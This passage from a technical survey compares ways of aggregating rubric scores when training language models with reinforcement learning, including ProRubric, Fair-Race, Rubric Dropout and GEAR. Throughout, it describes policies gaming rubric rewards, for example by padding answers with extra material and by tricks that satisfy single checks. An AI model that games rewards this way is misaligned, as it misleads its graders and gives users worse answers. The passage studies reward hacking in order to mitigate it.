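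The researchers also trained the same model to imitate answers that other researchers had selected as the best of six by rubric score. This raised its appropriateness even more, to 66.3, and its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. But it lost five points on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, where ProRubric gained three. The result shows that a rubric can be useful for choosing training examples even where using it directly as a reward does harm.

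### Is the grouping responsible?

The last two rows of the table are evidence against a special role for dimensions. A judge that reads the flat list and gives one overall rating does as well as ProRubric, as does a version of ProRubric with everything merged into a single dimension. Neither alternative gives separate credit for each check. With Qwen3-8B, the overall rating reached 47.6 on appropriateness, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the additive rule. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that an overall rating worked better than adding up the checks.

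Using several dimensions may still help the policy learn. With a single dimension, all responses in about two thirds of the groups got the same reward, so GRPO could learn nothing from those groups. This may be why the single-dimension version has a lower rubric score.

The case for ProRubric is stronger in science. Additive training lowered appropriateness there by 11.2 points, measured on a different set of general criteria. ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while neither grouping the original checks nor using an overall rating recovered more than 3.2. The rewritten descriptions may have made long, technical requirements easier to judge. In creative and practical writing, however, additive training raised appropriateness by 16 points.

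The comparison also doesn't show that strict conjunction works, because ProRubric doesn't calculate it. The judge reads a dimension's description and gives one verdict, and no program checks whether the answer met every original requirement. Each dimension is therefore a compound requirement, and judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study often passed incomplete answers on requirements of this kind. The edit test shows the same weakness, since partly meeting a check raised ProRubric's reward by 3.3 points, compared with 2.2 under the additive rule.

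ProRubric also continues to reward added material. In a small comparison of 35 medical answers, appending substantial new content raised the additive reward by 41 points and ProRubric's by 49. Consistent with this, the policies' answers grew from an average of 3,000 characters before training to 9,800 with ProRubric and 11,700 with the additive rule. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes this to summing across dimensions, which the conjunctive rule does not change. The paper does not claim that strict conjunction is better than partial credit, which performed about equally well.

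### Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation

Sometimes a rubric includes the neglected quality but gives it too little weight. Xia and colleagues sorted the checks for chat prompts into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. As Qwen3-4B trained on the additive score, the total kept rising but communication style stopped improving. Scores on the conciseness checks, which made up a third of that dimension's weight, fell steadily.

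The dimensions overlap, so improvement in one can hide a decline in another. To separate them, the researchers removed from each dimension's score the part that the other dimensions could predict. The remaining scores for communication style and factual reliability both fell. The dimensions that improved carried much more weight, so the policy could raise its total score while getting worse at the rest.

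Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation compares the answers to a prompt within each dimension before combining the results. If $r_{i,d}$ is answer $i$'s score on dimension $d$, and $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the group's mean and standard deviation on that dimension, then

$$A_{i,d} = \frac{r_{i,d} - \mu_d}{\sigma_d}, \qquad R_i = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} A_{i,d}.$$

$D$ is the number of dimensions in the prompt's rubric. GRPO then standardises $R_i$ across the group as usual. The first step gives each dimension the same spread, however many checks it has. The equal-dimension rule described earlier doesn't do this, because it only averages the dimension scores. The example below compares the two methods on four invented answers and two dimensions.

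| Answer | Content | Style | Plain average, standardised | Fair-Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: full but wordy | 1.0 | 0.4 | +0.78 | 0 |
| Q: full and concise | 1.0 | 0.6 | +1.18 | +1.41 |
| R: empty but concise | 0 | 0.6 | −0.78 | 0 |
| S: empty and wordy | 0 | 0.4 | −1.18 | −1.41 |

Under the plain average, content affects the result most because its scores vary more, so training makes the wordy answer P more likely. With Fair-Race, training doesn't make P more likely, because its weaker style cancels its advantage in content.

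Xia and colleagues compared their method with a simpler remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which removes a random 30 to 50% of each rubric's checks from the reward at every training step. A trick that satisfies one check then earns credit only some of the time. The selection is the same for all answers to a prompt. The table gives average scores over the last third of training, using the better of two dropout rates on each test for *Rubric Dropout*.

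| Test | Untrained | Additive | Rubric Dropout | Fair-Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 61.75 | 67.41 | 69.54 | 72.46 |
| ResearchQA | 60.65 | 79.56 | 81.76 | 83.16 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.36 | 40.71 | 44.95 | 49.70 |
| HealthBench | 34.59 | 53.76 | 55.54 | 55.68 |

Fair-Race beats the additive rule by 5.05, 3.60, 8.99 and 1.92 points respectively. It earned about the same total rubric reward during training as the additive rule, so its lead didn't come from slower learning. At the end of training, its Arena-Hard answers were 13% shorter. As the researchers' explanation predicts, its lead over Rubric Dropout is smallest in medicine, where the rubrics' weight was spread most evenly across dimensions.

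The plain average scored 64.76 on Arena-Hard, 2.65 points below the additive rule. Grouping checks and weighting each dimension equally can therefore make training worse, and the benefit depends on first comparing answers within each dimension. The largest gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is the least certain because the test has only 198 questions and the figures apparently come from one training run per method. In the ProRubric experiments, the difference between two methods on that test varied by 12 points between pairs of runs.

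In the example, Fair-Race gives R the same result as P, even though R contains nothing useful, because a difference of 0.2 in style counts as much as the whole range in content. Standardising can also magnify a judge's mistake. If a dimension has one check and the judge wrongly passes just one of eight answers, that answer gets +2.65 on the dimension. Treating dimensions equally is also a poor choice where safety should count for more than style.

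Block Dropout, a variant of Rubric Dropout, removes checks with similar meanings together, so that a remaining near-duplicate can't keep rewarding the same trick. It beat ordinary dropout in medicine and science at all three model sizes that Yang and colleagues tested. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups checks across many questions by the ability they test, and gives extra training credit for improvement on the weakest ability.

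Neither kind of dropout removes the underlying problem. In the 8-billion-parameter science run, a stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the checks removed, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

### Withholding credit when a prerequisite fails

GEAR, the graph-based method from *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, uses a language model to link the checks for each prompt before training. A link can be a weak prerequisite, a strong prerequisite or an activation condition. For example, a penalty for leaving out a medical caution applies only if the answer gives medical advice.

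If $p_i$ is the judge's estimate that check $i$ holds, GEAR replaces it with

$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{parents}(i)} \big(q_j + (1-q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

and then takes the usual weighted sum. The parents of a check are the checks it depends on. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ sets how much credit survives if a parent fails: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation condition.

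In the earlier example of finding a paper and then its first author's email address, suppose the judge is 95% sure that the address matches the paper the agent found but only 10% sure that it is the right paper. A flat sum scores the address at 0.95. If finding the right paper is a strong prerequisite, GEAR scores it at 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.27.

The researchers compared GEAR with a flat sum and with strict gating, which removes all credit from a check when one of its prerequisites fails. They trained Qwen2.5-7B three times with each rule.

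| Rule | HealthBench | WritingBench | PLawBench (legal reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| Strict gating | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 |

The links between checks have to be meaningful. When the researchers connected the checks at random, the HealthBench score fell to 55.8, below the flat sum's score. People preferred answers from the GEAR policy in 73% of comparisons that weren't ties, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the facts were right.

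Writing each prerequisite into the checks that depend on it and scoring with an ordinary sum, without a graph, produced more than half of GEAR's improvement, averaged over the three tests and two policies. Clearer checks and a better scoring rule therefore both seem to help.

Strict gating may do worse than the flat sum because one mistaken verdict on a prerequisite cancels valid credit for the checks that depend on it. A program that applied ProRubric's conjunctive rule to separate verdicts would have the same weakness. GEAR also discards some valid credit, but in 300 human-labelled cases it kept 65% of the credit for checks whose prerequisites were met, compared with 23% under strict gating.

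### Adding what is missing

No scoring rule can reward a requirement that the rubric doesn't contain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added one fixed check to every rubric, that the answer addresses the question, stays within its scope and suits the person asking. With the additive rule, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping the original checks did. It also raised ProRubric from 36.8 to 43.1 and the overall rating from 36.7 to 44.1. The new check covers almost the same thing as the test, so these gains overstate the improvement. They still show that better rubric content and a better scoring method can work together.

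Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one model write an answer that passes every check but has a serious fault, such as naming Paris as the capital of France and then placing France in Asia. A second model revises the rubric to catch the fault, and this repeats for up to seven rounds. The resulting rubrics picked the better answer in 77.1% of pairs, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the strongest alternative. In training, they gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. *MetaRubric* (2026) makes such repairs during training, using the policy's own errors to revise checks and change the weights of groups of checks.

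A conventional reward model can capture qualities that nobody has written into a rubric. Xia and colleagues removed the overlap among a rubric's dimensions and added one more, consisting of the part of a Skywork reward model's scores that the rubric's dimensions could not predict. This raised the average Arena-Hard score to 79.58, compared with 72.46 for Fair-Race and 77.08 for the reward model alone. Arena-Hard favours a method trained to predict preferences, since a judge's preferences decide the score. Even so, in this chat experiment the opaque reward model trained a better policy than the readable rubric did, whether or not the checks were grouped.
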